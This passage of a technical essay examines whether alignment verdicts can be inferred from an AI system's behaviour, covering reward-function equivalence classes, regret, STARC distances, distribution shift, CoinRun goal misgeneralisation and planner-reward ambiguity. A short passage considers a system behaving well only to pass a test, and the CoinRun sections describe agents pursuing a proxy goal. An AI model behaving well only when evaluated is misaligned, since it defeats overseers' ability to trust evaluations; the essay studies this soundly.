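h(f(R₁)) = h(f(R₂)).

Skalse and Abate prove this as a general lemma about anything an observer can compute from the data. Therefore, if a definition of "aligned" depends only on the policy, an evaluator who knows the policy will reach the same verdict in that environment for every reward function in the class.

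The data must show the policy in every state that matters to the verdict. Brown and colleagues require low regret from every state, including states the system never enters. A perfect optimiser's runs do not show what it would do in those states, so they may not be enough to settle the verdict. An evaluator can avoid this problem by averaging regret over the starting states only, because what the system would do in a state it never enters does not affect its expected return from the start.

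The optimal-policy definition depends on every policy that is optimal for the system, so applying it requires more than the observed policy. Suppose an observer sees a perfect optimiser always ask, but cannot assume that it would sometimes act if it were indifferent. The reward function (1, 1) then remains possible. The system counts as aligned under (2, −10) but not under (1, 1), even though the observed policy has zero regret in both cases.

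### Whether this makes the result trivial

If the verdict depends only on the policy, an evaluator who knows the policy and the intended reward function can calculate the regret directly, without considering the system's own reward function. Finding the equivalence class and checking every member of it then seems unnecessary.

The objection also works in the other direction. If a verdict never varies within a class, an evaluator could write a table listing the verdict for each possible set of data. Every invariant verdict is therefore a function of the data, and an evaluator cannot learn more from invariance than the behaviour already showed. Skalse and Abate make a similar concession about one of their own results, calling it "perhaps obvious" that observing an optimal policy provides enough information to construct one.

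The objection is correct for regret in a single environment, but much weaker for the ranking definition. The noisy assistant follows only one policy, but its choice probabilities determine how its reward function ranks all policies, including those it will never follow. To infer this ranking from the policy, an observer needs a behavioural model and the theory of which reward functions fit the policy.

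A perfect optimiser's behaviour reveals less about its reward function. Suppose again that the assistant can also refuse the task, and that the intended reward function gives 1 for asking, 0.8 for acting and 0 for refusing. A candidate reward function that differs only in giving 0.7 for acting ranks the three actions in the same order, but it ranks some policies differently. For example, a policy that asks 75% of the time and otherwise refuses is worth 0.75 under both functions. That is less than always acting is worth under the intended function (0.8), but more than it is worth under the candidate (0.7).

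A perfect optimiser would always ask under either reward function, so the ranking verdict is not invariant for it. A noisy chooser would act slightly less often if acting were worth 0.7, and an observer with enough data could detect the difference. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment, except one with one state and two actions, has some reward functions for which the set of optimal policies does not determine the ranking.

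An evaluator can also check for invariance before collecting any data, to learn which definitions a given kind of evidence can support. For example, a developer might require that the assistant regard harm as worse than the good ending. The check shows that no record of the assistant asking and acting could settle whether it meets this requirement.

### How much each definition assumes

Low regret may not be enough. Skalse and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm may not find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, not just the top ones. But this requirement is very strict. When Brown and colleagues tried large tests that included many comparisons between two poor drives, almost no reward function passed.

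The ranking definition also depends more on the behavioural model. Calculating regret from a known policy requires no model of how the system chooses. Skalse and Abate show that an evaluator who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice will still infer the correct optimal policies for any system that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The inferred ranking is reliable only if the system is Boltzmann-rational, although the evaluator can be wrong about how strongly it favours better actions.

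For example, suppose an assistant with the intended reward function asks 90% of the time, acts 5% of the time and refuses 5% of the time, regardless of the stakes. An evaluator who assumed Boltzmann-rational choice would correctly infer that asking is best, but would also infer that acting and refusing are equally good, when they are worth 0.8 and 0.

### Definitions by content or motive

The content definition fails the check even for the noisy assistant. If "aligned" means that the assistant ranks harm below the good ending, it is aligned under (2, −10) and misaligned under (0, 8), and both reward functions fit its behaviour.

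Some definitions that seem to be about ranking have the same problem. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) grades a learned reward function by how closely its ranking of runs matches that of the true reward function. It doesn't grade by optimal policies because they are impractical to find in the paper's long, continuous tasks. The score is useful when a developer can inspect the learned reward function, but when an evaluator has to infer the function from behaviour, reward functions that explain the behaviour equally well can get different scores.

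The ask-or-act example has three possible runs. The intended reward function ranks the good ending first, asking second and harm last. The function (0, 8) reverses this order, although it gives every policy the same expected return. The function (2, −1) produces the intended order, but an assistant that optimised it would always act.

Defining alignment by motive fails in a similar way. "It asks because it wants to avoid harm" attributes a low value of y to the assistant, but the assistant's choices are equally compatible with a high value. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies observational equivalence to hypotheses about a language model's alignment, whether the evaluation records full transcripts or only summary scores. An evaluator cannot decide between the hypothesis that a system behaves well for the user's sake and the hypothesis that it does so to pass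 the test if both predict the same records.

Motives still matter, because assistants with the reward functions (2, −10) and (0, 8) would behave very differently if harm became more likely.

### When the intended reward function is uncertain too

So far the evaluator has known the intended reward function exactly. In practice, people often have to infer it from what the designers or users say and do, and that evidence also fits a class of reward functions. The verdict must then be the same for every pairing of a reward function that might be the system's with one that might be the intended one.

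The regret definition needs adjusting to meet this condition. Potential shaping and successor redistribution of the intended reward function leave the regret unchanged in the same environment. But doubling every intended reward, which changes the units without changing the designers' preferences, raises the noisy assistant's regret from 0.054 to 0.108, which is over the tolerance of 0.1.

An evaluator can solve this by dividing the regret by the range of the intended reward function. The range is the difference in expected return between the best policy and the worst. In the example, the range is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the normalised regret is 0.054 / 0.2 = 0.269. Doubling the rewards doubles both the regret and the range, so the ratio stays the same. On this scale, a tolerance of 0.1 is half the range, which is why a coin toss would pass.

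Normalising is not enough if the evidence about the designers is weak. If the evaluator knows only that the designers would always choose to ask, the intended reward function could be (2, −10) or (−10, 10), which makes acting worth −8. With refusal available at a reward of 0, the noisy assistant's regret is about 6% of the range in the first case and 27% in the second, so a tolerance of 10% would give opposite verdicts. The optimal-policy verdict would be the same in both cases, because always asking is the only optimal policy under either reward function.

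In their driving experiments, Brown and colleagues had to infer the tester's reward function. They included a question in the test only if the difference in value was large enough under the average of the plausible reward functions. They also tried requiring a high probability that the difference was large enough, and found similar results. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives guarantees for a population of requirements instead of assuming a single true reward function. It does not settle whether that population captures what people intend.

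### Measuring the distance between reward functions

The ranking definition classifies a system only as aligned or not aligned. A system whose reward function makes acting worth 0.7 instead of 0.8 fails, just as it would if acting were worth −8. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for "standardised reward comparison", develops a family of distances between reward functions that can separate small differences from serious ones.

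The calculation has three steps. The first replaces each reward function with a standard representative, chosen so that two functions have the same representative exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and successor redistribution. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy π and replace the reward for each step with

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′) − V^π(s)],

where V^π is the expected return of π under R and E is the average over the next state S′. The second step divides the result by a measure of its size, which removes positive scaling. The third step measures the ordinary numerical distance between the two standardised functions.

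Suppose π chooses between asking, acting and refusing with equal probability. Its expected return under the intended reward function is (1 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 = 0.6. Asking therefore gets a standardised reward of 0.4, acting 0.2 and refusing −0.6. Acting gets 0.2 whether it ends well or in harm, because averaging over the next state removes the difference. The functions (2, −10) and (0, 8) have the same representative, so the distance between them is zero.

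Zero distance means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Standardisation removes potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling, which are exactly the changes that preserve this ranking. If two functions still differ after standardisation, they rank some pair of policies differently.

The distance also limits the loss a disagreement can cause. If someone replaces one policy with another that the system's reward function ranks at least as high, the intended return may fall. Skalse and colleagues prove that the largest possible fall, as a share of the intended function's range, is between L and U times the distance, where L and U are constants that depend on the environment and on which distance in the family the evaluator uses. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

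The table gives three examples with refusal available. Size and distance are each the square root of a sum of squares weighted by the probability of each next state, and the distance is halved so that it lies between 0 and 1.

| Value of acting under the system's reward function | Distance from the intended function | Largest possible loss, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
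| −8 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

The loss of 0.10 comes from replacing a policy that always acts with one that asks 70% of the time and otherwise refuses. If the system's reward function values acting at 0.7, it ranks the two policies equally, but the intended return falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

An evaluator could call a system aligned if the reward function ascribed to it is within some threshold distance of the intended one. For the noisy assistant, the verdict is the same whichever reward function in its class the evaluator ascribes to it, because they are all at zero distance from one another and so equally far from the intended one. For a perfect optimiser that always asks, the reward functions in all three rows of the table fit the evidence, and the verdict depends on which one the evaluator ascribes to it.

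Skalse and colleagues tested how well these distances correlate with regret on 49,152 pairs of reward functions. They used random environments with 32 states and four actions, which were small enough for exact calculation. The correlation was 0.856 for a standard version of the distance, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier measures.

In a continuous simulation of a robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances from samples. Two reward functions that differed only by potential shaping had a true distance of zero but an estimated distance of about 0.9. The estimate for a reward function and its opposite was about 1.7. The estimates still put the reward functions in the expected order of similarity, but an evaluator who applied a fixed threshold to these estimates could reject a system whose reward function ranked every policy as intended.

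STARC distances also depend on the environment's transition probabilities, because successor redistribution does. For example, the distance between the functions (2, −10) and (0, 8) is zero only when acting leads to harm exactly one time in ten. Skalse and colleagues advise anyone planning to use a learned reward function in a new environment to calculate the distance with that environment's probabilities.

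## Repeating the check in a changed environment

Evaluators usually gather evidence in one environment, such as a simulator, but want a verdict about another. They keep the equivalence class of reward functions that fit the evidence and repeat the check with the new environment's probabilities. For each reward function in the class, they work out what a system with that function would do in the new environment, then score the result with the intended reward function.

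This is easy if the system does not react to the change. Suppose that acting in the ask-or-act example now leads to harm half the time, but the noisy assistant still acts 26.9% of the time. The intended reward function now values acting at

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.

This is 5 less than asking, so the assistant's regret rises from 0.054 to about 1.34. That exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, so the assistant is now misaligned. The verdict is still invariant, because it depends only on the policy.

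A system that notices the change and adjusts its choices is harder to judge, because reward functions that explained its old policy equally well may lead to different new policies. From here on, we assume that the system knows the new environment exactly, since doubts about its beliefs would complicate the judgement further.

### Four kinds of change

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list five things that can change in a single step of interaction: the starting states, the agent's observations, the mechanism that turns its policy into actions, the transition probabilities and the rewards. They examined published benchmark results and tested three standard learning algorithms in small grid worlds. Which algorithm did best depended on what had changed, so they argue that robustness to one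 kind of change does not show robustness to another.

Equivalent reward functions need similar care, because a difference between them may be harmless under one change and not under another. Four changes matter most here:

- Actions may have new transition probabilities, as when acting becomes more likely to cause harm.
- The discount factor may be different.
- The system may reach states that it could not reach before.
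- It may start from different states.

Newly reachable states usually result from new transition probabilities or new starting states, but they raise a distinct problem, so the table treats each change separately. The third column assumes that each action has the same transition probabilities as before, and the fourth assumes that the new starting states were already reachable. "Harmless" means that the two reward functions still rank all policies in the same order or, in the last row, still have the same optimal policies.

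| Difference between the reward functions | New transition probabilities | New discount factor | Newly reachable states | New starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Can matter | Harmless | Harmless |
| Successor redistribution | Can matter | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Masking of unreachable steps | Can matter | Harmless | Can matter | Harmless |
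| Other optimality-preserving changes | Can matter | Can matter | Harmless | Harmless |

Potential shaping survives new transition probabilities because it lowers the return of every run by the potential of its starting state, however likely that run is. But the shaping must use the potential of the actual next state. If rewards may depend only on the state and the action, the best substitute is the average potential of the next state. That average depends on the old transition probabilities, so this form of shaping can fail when they change.

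Successor redistribution keeps the expected reward of each action fixed in every state, so it is harmless even if the starting state or discount rate changes, but it may not be if the probabilities of the next states change. Masking is harmless only while the masked steps remain unreachable.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same preferences between all lotteries over runs exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. Such pairs rank policies the same way under any transition probabilities, and so do a few other pairs. For example, suppose that only one action in one state is rewarded, and that it earns 1 or 0.5 depending on the next state. Swapping the two numbers never changes the ranking of policies, because under either function the better policy is the one that takes the rewarded action more, with early occasions counting for more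 than late ones.

If the discount factor may also change, most potential shaping is no longer safe. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant remains safe, as does adding a constant to every reward if runs never end. Amin and Singh treat these two changes as differences only in representation.

### A new probability of harm

When acting leads to harm half the time, the intended reward function, (2, −10), values acting at −4. Its rival (0, 8) values acting at

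0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.

Asking is still worth 1 under both reward functions. A perfect optimiser with the intended function would ask, while one with the rival function would act and lose 5 by the designers' standard. A noisy assistant with the rival function and β = 5 would act almost every time. The two functions gave every policy the same expected return when the probability of harm was 0.1, but now they rank asking and acting in opposite orders.

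The other reward functions in the class now lead to different choices too. Acting is now worth 4 − 4x under every pair on the line y = 8 − 9x, which is more than 1 if x is below 0.75, so an assistant with one of those pairs would act. Under the reward function (0.8, 0.8), which gives both endings the same reward, acting is still worth 0.8, and the assistant would ask.

A safer environment also separates the reward functions in the class. If acting leads to harm only 5% of the time, acting is worth 1.4 under the intended function, more than asking. Assistants with (0.8, 0.8) or (0, 8) would keep asking and so lose 0.4. Here the indifferent assistant is too cautious.

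Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result as their Theorem 4.2. Take any reward function R₁ and any two sets of transition probabilities, old and new. For each state and action where the probabilities differ, choose any number L(s, a). Then there is a reward function R₂ such that

E_old[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E_old[R₁(s, a, S′)] for every s and a,

E_new[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a) wherever the probabilities differ.

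E_old and E_new are averages over the next state, using the old and new probabilities respectively. The first condition makes R₂ a successor redistribution of R₁, so we cannot use the old behaviour to tell them apart. The second condition lets the expected reward of every affected action take any value in the new environment.

The proof treats each state and action separately. The unknowns are the rewards for the possible next states, and each condition is a linear equation in them. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, because each adds up to 1, so the two equations cannot contradict each other and a solution always exists. In the ask-or-act example, the equations are

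0.9x + 0.1y = 0.8 and 0.5x + 0.5y = L.

Setting L to −4 gives the intended pair, (2, −10). Setting it to 4 gives (0, 8), and setting it to 100 gives (−24, 224). An assistant with any of these reward functions would have behaved the same way in the old environment.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it lands with equal probability on the square to its right, the one above that or the one below that. The other three directions work similarly. One reward function might give 1 for each of the three squares on the right and −1 for each of the three on the left. Another might give −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each of the diagonal ones, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. If the floor stops being slippery,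 trying to go right always leads to the square directly to the right. The first function still gives 1 for this, but the second gives −1, so an agent with the second function would go left.

### Why a small change can be enough

Skalse and Abate show that a reward function inferred in one environment is not guaranteed to be nearly right in a very similar one. Their Theorem 52 covers every data source that is unaffected by successor redistribution, including the behaviour of perfect optimisers and of noisily rational agents. If the transition probabilities change at all, even for one action in one state, reward functions that fit such data equally well may have different optimal policies in the new environment.

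STARC distance measures how much two reward functions disagree, with a maximum of 1. By Theorem 53, every equivalence class contains pairs of reward functions whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1, however small the change to the environment.

Suppose R is a reward function, and D is another function that has an expected reward of zero for every action in the old environment but affects the ranking of policies in the new one. Then R + αD belongs to the same class as R for every number α. If α is a large enough positive number, D dominates the total, and if α is a large enough negative number, −D dominates. Standardisation removes the difference in size and leaves two functions that are almost exact opposites.

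The result holds for every class, so an evaluator cannot avoid it by assuming that the system's true reward function is typical. Whatever the true function is, the evidence also fits functions that would lead to very different behaviour after the change.

This matters when developers study a system in a simulator whose physics differs slightly from the real world, as Skalse and colleagues note. A mistake about the original environment has a similar effect. Suppose the probability of harm during testing was 11%, but the evaluator believes it was 10%. An assistant with the intended reward function would value acting at 0.68 and ask 83.2% of the time. The evaluator would correctly infer that acting is worth 0.68 on average, but would look for pairs on the line 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.68. The intended pair is not on this line, so the evaluator would exclude the true reward function.

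### A new discount factor

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 now, or move to a middle state for no reward and collect 6 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the agent waits.

Now give the middle state a potential of 10 and the other states a potential of zero. Entering the middle state gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, and leaving it loses 10, so the two rewards for waiting become 9 and −4. Waiting is still worth

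9 + 0.9 × (−4) = 5.4,

and the agent's behaviour is the same. If the discount factor falls to 0.8, the original reward function values waiting at 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and an agent that follows it takes the 5. The shaped function values waiting at

9 + 0.8 × (−4) = 5.8,

so an agent that follows this function still waits.

If the original function is the intended one, waiting loses only 0.2. But with just these two choices, 0.2 is also the full range between the best and worst policies. The same mistake can therefore be small in absolute regret and as large as possible in normalised regret.

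Skalse and Abate use a similar three-state example to explain their Theorems 54 and 55. Raising the potential of the middle state by X adds (γ₁ − γ₂)X to the value of waiting, where γ₁ is the old discount factor and γ₂ the new one. This has no effect if the factors are equal, but if they differ even slightly, a large enough X, positive or negative, can reverse the choice.

Theorem 54 generalises this to every data source that cannot detect potential shaping. None of them can guarantee the correct optimal policies under a different discount factor. By Theorem 55, the distance between members of a class can again get arbitrarily close to 1. The only exception is an environment where the agent's actions never affect the probabilities of the next state. The agent then never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so its discount factor does not affect which policies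 are optimal.

### How extreme the rival reward functions have to be

In all four theorems, the size of the change is fixed first, and the rival reward function can then be as extreme as necessary. Any single rival becomes harmless if the change is small enough. For example, an assistant with the reward function (0, 8) would keep asking until the probability of harm exceeded 12.5%.

The smaller the change in the environment, therefore, the stranger a rival reward function must be to produce different behaviour. Suppose asking is still worth 1. If the probability of harm rises from 10% to 11%, a perfect optimiser whose reward function is in the class would switch to acting only if it valued harm at more than 18.8. If the probability rises only to 10.1%, it would have to value harm at more than 180.8.

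An evaluator who could limit the size of the rewards would rule out such functions. Suppose the rewards for the good ending and for harm must both lie between −10 and 10. The old evidence then leaves only the part of the line where x is between −0.22 and 2. Of the remaining functions, the one that most favours acting after an increase in danger is about (−0.22, 10). Under it, acting is better than asking once the probability of harm passes about 12%. The table shows how this threshold depends on the limit.

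| Limit on the two rewards | Probabilities of harm at which every member of the class favours asking |
|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| −100 to 100 | 9.82% to 10.18% |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 9.98% to 10.02% |
| None | 10% only |

In the first row, the lower threshold comes from the intended function, which favours acting when the probability of harm is below 8.3%. With looser limits, other reward functions in the class switch first.

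Similar limits help when the discount factor changes. In the waiting example, if the immediate reward stays at 5 and the two rewards for waiting must lie between −10 and 10, every equivalent reward function favours waiting for discount factors between 0.86 and about 0.978.

These thresholds apply to perfect optimisers. A noisy assistant changes its behaviour gradually, so different reward functions can lead to different verdicts sooner. If the probability of harm is 11% and β is 5, an assistant with the intended reward function has a regret of about 0.05, and one with the reward function (−0.22, 10) has a regret of about 0.12. With a tolerance of 0.1, the first is aligned and the second is misaligned, although asking is still the best action under both reward functions.

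The example also has only one decision. In an endless run with a discount factor of 0.99, an error repeated at every step totals 100 times the error at one step, so a much smaller change could matter.

Limiting the rewards is reasonable only if the evaluator has independent reason to think that the system's reward function falls within the limit. Skalse and Abate point out that, for any restriction, the guarantee applies only if both the true reward function and the candidates satisfy it. A developer who wrote the training reward knows what limits it satisfies, but the system may have learned to pursue something else.

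### Rewards that depend on what happens next

Theorems 52 and 53 also require that the reward can vary with the next state. If it can depend only on the state and the action, successor redistribution cannot change it, and Skalse and Abate confirm that the two theorems no longer apply.

In the ask-or-act example, the single inferred reward of 0.8 for acting would then apply whatever the probability of harm, so the candidate reward functions would not disagree after the change. But the intended reward function would not be among them, because its reward for acting is 0.8 when harm is rare and −4 when harm is common.

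The evaluator could instead treat the good ending and the harm as separate states, with rewards for leaving them. Skalse and colleagues mention this standard conversion between the two kinds of reward function. It makes every reward depend only on a state and an action, but the averaged form of potential shaping brings the ambiguity back.

For example, ignore discounting on the extra step and give the good ending a potential of 2 and harm a potential of −18. With the old probabilities, the average potential after acting is

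0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−18) = 0,

so the reward for acting stays the same. The reward for leaving the good ending falls by 2, from 2 to 0, and the reward for leaving harm rises by 18, from −10 to 8. These are the rewards of the rival function, (0, 8). To exclude it, the evaluator would have to know something about how the system values the endings themselves.

Theorems 54 and 55 likewise stop applying under some restrictions, for instance if every candidate reward function rewards only a single step, because no two such functions differ by potential shaping. This restriction might suit a game with one prize, but the waiting example doesn't satisfy it, because it rewards both taking the 5 and waiting.

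### New states and the CoinRun experiments

Limiting the size of rewards gives no protection when a system reaches states the evidence did not cover. In CoinRun, any limit that allows the intended reward of 10 for getting the coin also allows the rival reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end of the level. The rival reward function is also simple, unlike one that assigns harm a reward of 180.8.

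Moving the coin changes the starting state, since the layout of the level is part of the state. From the new starting states, the agent can take steps that no run on the training levels included, so rewards that could previously vary without changing behaviour now affect it.

CoinRun was an experiment on learning, not on inferring a reward function from behaviour, but both problems arise because the two reward functions gave the same rewards in the training levels. Those rewards could not favour learning one function over the other, and an observer could not tell the two apart from the system's behaviour in those levels.

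The experiments date from 2021 and used neural networks that are small by present standards. Besides the original test with randomly placed coins, Langosco and colleagues trained several systems, each on a set of levels with a different share of randomly placed coins. They counted two kinds of failure separately. In a failure of capability, the player died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end. In goal misgeneralisation, the player missed the coin but competently reached the end. Goal misgeneralisation became less common as the share of randomly placed coins rose. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a share of 2% was enough to prevent it, and this was the smallest share above zero that the original experiments tried.

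The follow-up paper *CoinRun* used 100,000 generated levels and 200 million training steps. It suggests that the trained system's small lead over the random baseline came from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, because the system did not seek out the coin. An evaluator who looked only at the 59% success rate might have concluded that the system's goal was partly to get the coin.

Another replication, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), widened the range of coin positions during training. A system trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. The training levels did not guarantee this outcome, because a reward function that valued coins only in that section, and the far end otherwise, would have fitted them just as well.

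Skalse and colleagues observe that when two environments have very different reachable states, the reward function an algorithm infers depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to favour some explanations over others that fit equally well. The same seems to be true of what a system learns to pursue. Its bias favoured running right when the coin was always at the end, and going to the coin when the coin was in the last fifth. The worst case in the theorems therefore does not always happen, but an evaluator would need to know the system's tendencies before relying on a better outcome.

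### Training on the levels where the goals diverge

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how to keep a system from learning the wrong goal during training. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly by the true goal, as in most mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. The danger arises when such levels are rare in training but common in the later environment.

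Their first theorem explains why ordinary training can fail. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy gets the best possible return on the other 99% and falls short by at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. If training stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best, it may stop at this policy. Now suppose that 95% of the later levels are distinguishing, and that pursuing the proxy can reduce the return by more than 0.8 on each. The policy's average return may then be more than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 below the best possible.

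Minimax-regret training instead aims to minimise regret on the worst mix of levels. A second algorithm, the adversary, looks for levels where the system's regret is high, and the system trains on those. If the system ignores cheese outside the corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more of them.

The policy can see which level it is in, so a perfect policy would have zero regret in every level. The second theorem guarantees that if training gets within 0.01 of this ideal, the regret is at most 0.01 in every level, and therefore in every mix of levels. An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee in proportion to how far it falls short.

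In the ask-or-act example, each probability of harm can be treated as a level. An assistant with the reward function (0, 8) has no regret when the probability is 10%, but its regret is 5 at 50% and 11 at 100%. An adversary that could vary the probability would find the high probabilities and train the assistant on them. If the assistant ended up with low regret at every probability, an evaluator could call it aligned across that range without knowing its reward function. The verdict would again depend only on the policy, but the policy would cover many environments instead of one.

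The guarantee requires access to the distinguishing levels before deployment, though nobody has to identify them or the proxy in advance. The training reward must also be correct in those levels. A developer who rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere would reinforce the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method in three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first and on a dish in the second, so the proxies were "go to the corner" and "go to the dish". In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training levels and plentiful in the test levels, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting too many. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and the researchers also tested 0% and 100% for comparison.

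Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels led to the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the first and third worlds. In the second, about 1% was enough. In the first world, every version of minimax-regret training the researchers tried was robust at 1%, and some were robust at lower shares.

The strongest version worked in all three worlds at every share above zero. It could edit existing levels to produce similar ones, and it calculated the exact best possible return in each level. This was practical because the mazes were small enough to solve with a graph algorithm. In most realistic tasks, a developer would have to estimate the best return from what the system had already achieved.

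In the world with keys and chests, chests were rare in the distinguishing levels, so the system seldom achieved a high return there by chance. The estimate of how much better the system could do was therefore too low, and the adversary selected too few of these levels. The version that combined level editing with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

Current methods therefore fall short of the theorem even in small worlds. They also depend on which levels the adversary can produce. In the main experiments, edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so the adversary had no distinguishing levels to use when the training mix contained none. In a further test, edits could create distinguishing levels, and the same method prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the training mix started with none.

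## Allowing for a system that pursues no reward

The verdicts so far depend on the assumptions that the assistant pursues some reward function and that the evaluator knows how it turns rewards into choices. Both assumptions may be false. The assistant may have no goal, only habits that particular situations trigger. For example, it might ask 73.1% of the time because training left it with that tendency, without ever considering the consequences of acting.

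An evaluator who allows for this no longer knows the behavioural model. Each candidate explanation then pairs a reward function with a way of getting from rewards to behaviour.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied an observer who tries to infer a person's reward function without assuming that the person is rational. Their argument applies equally to an AI system. They call the link between reward and behaviour a planner, p. A planner takes a reward function R and produces a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skills, errors and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if

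p(R) = π.

Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the indifferent planner. It describes a system that acts from habit, since the reward plays no part in the behaviour.

Another compatible pair uses a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The matching reward function gives 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other.

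Any compatible pair can also be reversed. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

In the ask-or-act example, suppose the rewards are as intended and the planner is noisy choice with β = 5. The reversed pair reverses the sign of every reward, giving −1 for asking, −2 for the good ending and 10 for harm, and its planner makes worse actions more likely. Under these rewards, acting is worth −0.8 and asking −1. Asking is worse by 0.2, so the assistant asks 73.1% of the time.

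The two pairs make the same prediction in every environment, so testing the assistant elsewhere cannot distinguish between them. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this ambiguity with the kind Amin and Singh studied, which an observer can reduce by watching an optimal agent in more environments.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, compares the problem with two physical theories that no data could distinguish. In physics, the choice between them doesn't matter in practice, because either gives the right predictions. But someone who wanted to satisfy an agent's preferences would do opposite things depending on which reward function they attributed to it.

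Compromising between possible reward functions offers limited protection. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that any policy chosen without knowing the reward function has, under some reward function, at least half the worst possible regret. In the example, a policy that asks with probability q has a regret of 0.2(1 − q) under the intended reward function and 0.2q under its opposite, so one of the two is always at least 0.1, half the maximum of 0.2.

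### Why simplicity does not choose the right split

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Applying the planner in a compatible pair to its reward function produces the policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent and greedy pairs come close to this minimum, because a program that already has the policy needs only a few more symbols to produce them.

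Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs to its description, so simplicity cannot be used to tell a sensible account of an agent's goals from its opposite. This argument depends on using a programming language in which basic operations such as negation are short, because a contrived language could make any chosen pair the simplest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest pair. For people, it would have to specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to capture the exact size of this bias and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

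This part of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A complex explanation can still be the simplest one that works. If a person's behaviour really results from goals and biases, the shortest program that reproduces it might have to represent them. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, but the reversed pair would be almost as simple.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about one another's motives.

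### Verdicts about rewards and verdicts about conduct

Suppose we say that a system has a reward function if its behaviour can be explained as the pursuit of high total reward. This definition assumes that the system is not a reversed planner, which would pursue low totals. The assumption is a reasonable convention, but no experiment on the system's behaviour could establish it.

Without assumptions about the planner, verdicts about the assistant's reward function are not invariant. The reward function in the intended pair penalises harm and the one in the reversed pair rewards it, so the content definition gives opposite verdicts. The ranking definition also gives opposite verdicts, because the reversed reward function ranks all policies in the opposite order. The indifferent planner is compatible with any reward function, so an evaluator could pair it with whichever one supports the verdict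 they want.

Verdicts about conduct depend less on which pair the evaluator chooses. In the original environment, the assistant's regret is still the same under every compatible pair. In a new environment, two pairs lead to different regrets only if they predict different policies. The intended pair and its reversal always predict the same policy, so the evaluator need not choose between them. Under the indifferent planner, the old policy would continue, while a planner that pursues the intended rewards would adjust it. An evaluator can test which prediction is right.

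### A reward function for any set of habits

Habits also fit within the usual models of noisy choice. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, there is a reward function that makes it noisily optimal:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s).

The behavioural model here is the maximum causal entropy model. The number λ says how much the agent values randomness in its choices, and corresponds to 1/β. Three equations define its behaviour:

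Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(S′)]

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

P(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

V is the soft value of a state, which is the highest total the agent can expect from that state, including the bonus for randomness. The sum is over all actions available in s.

To find the soft value for the log-policy reward, suppose that it is zero in every state. The first equation then reduces to Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s). Putting this into the second gives

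V(s) = λ log Σ π(a | s) = λ log 1 = 0,

because the probabilities add up to 1. The supposition is therefore consistent, and the third equation gives P(a | s) = π(a | s), the observed policy.

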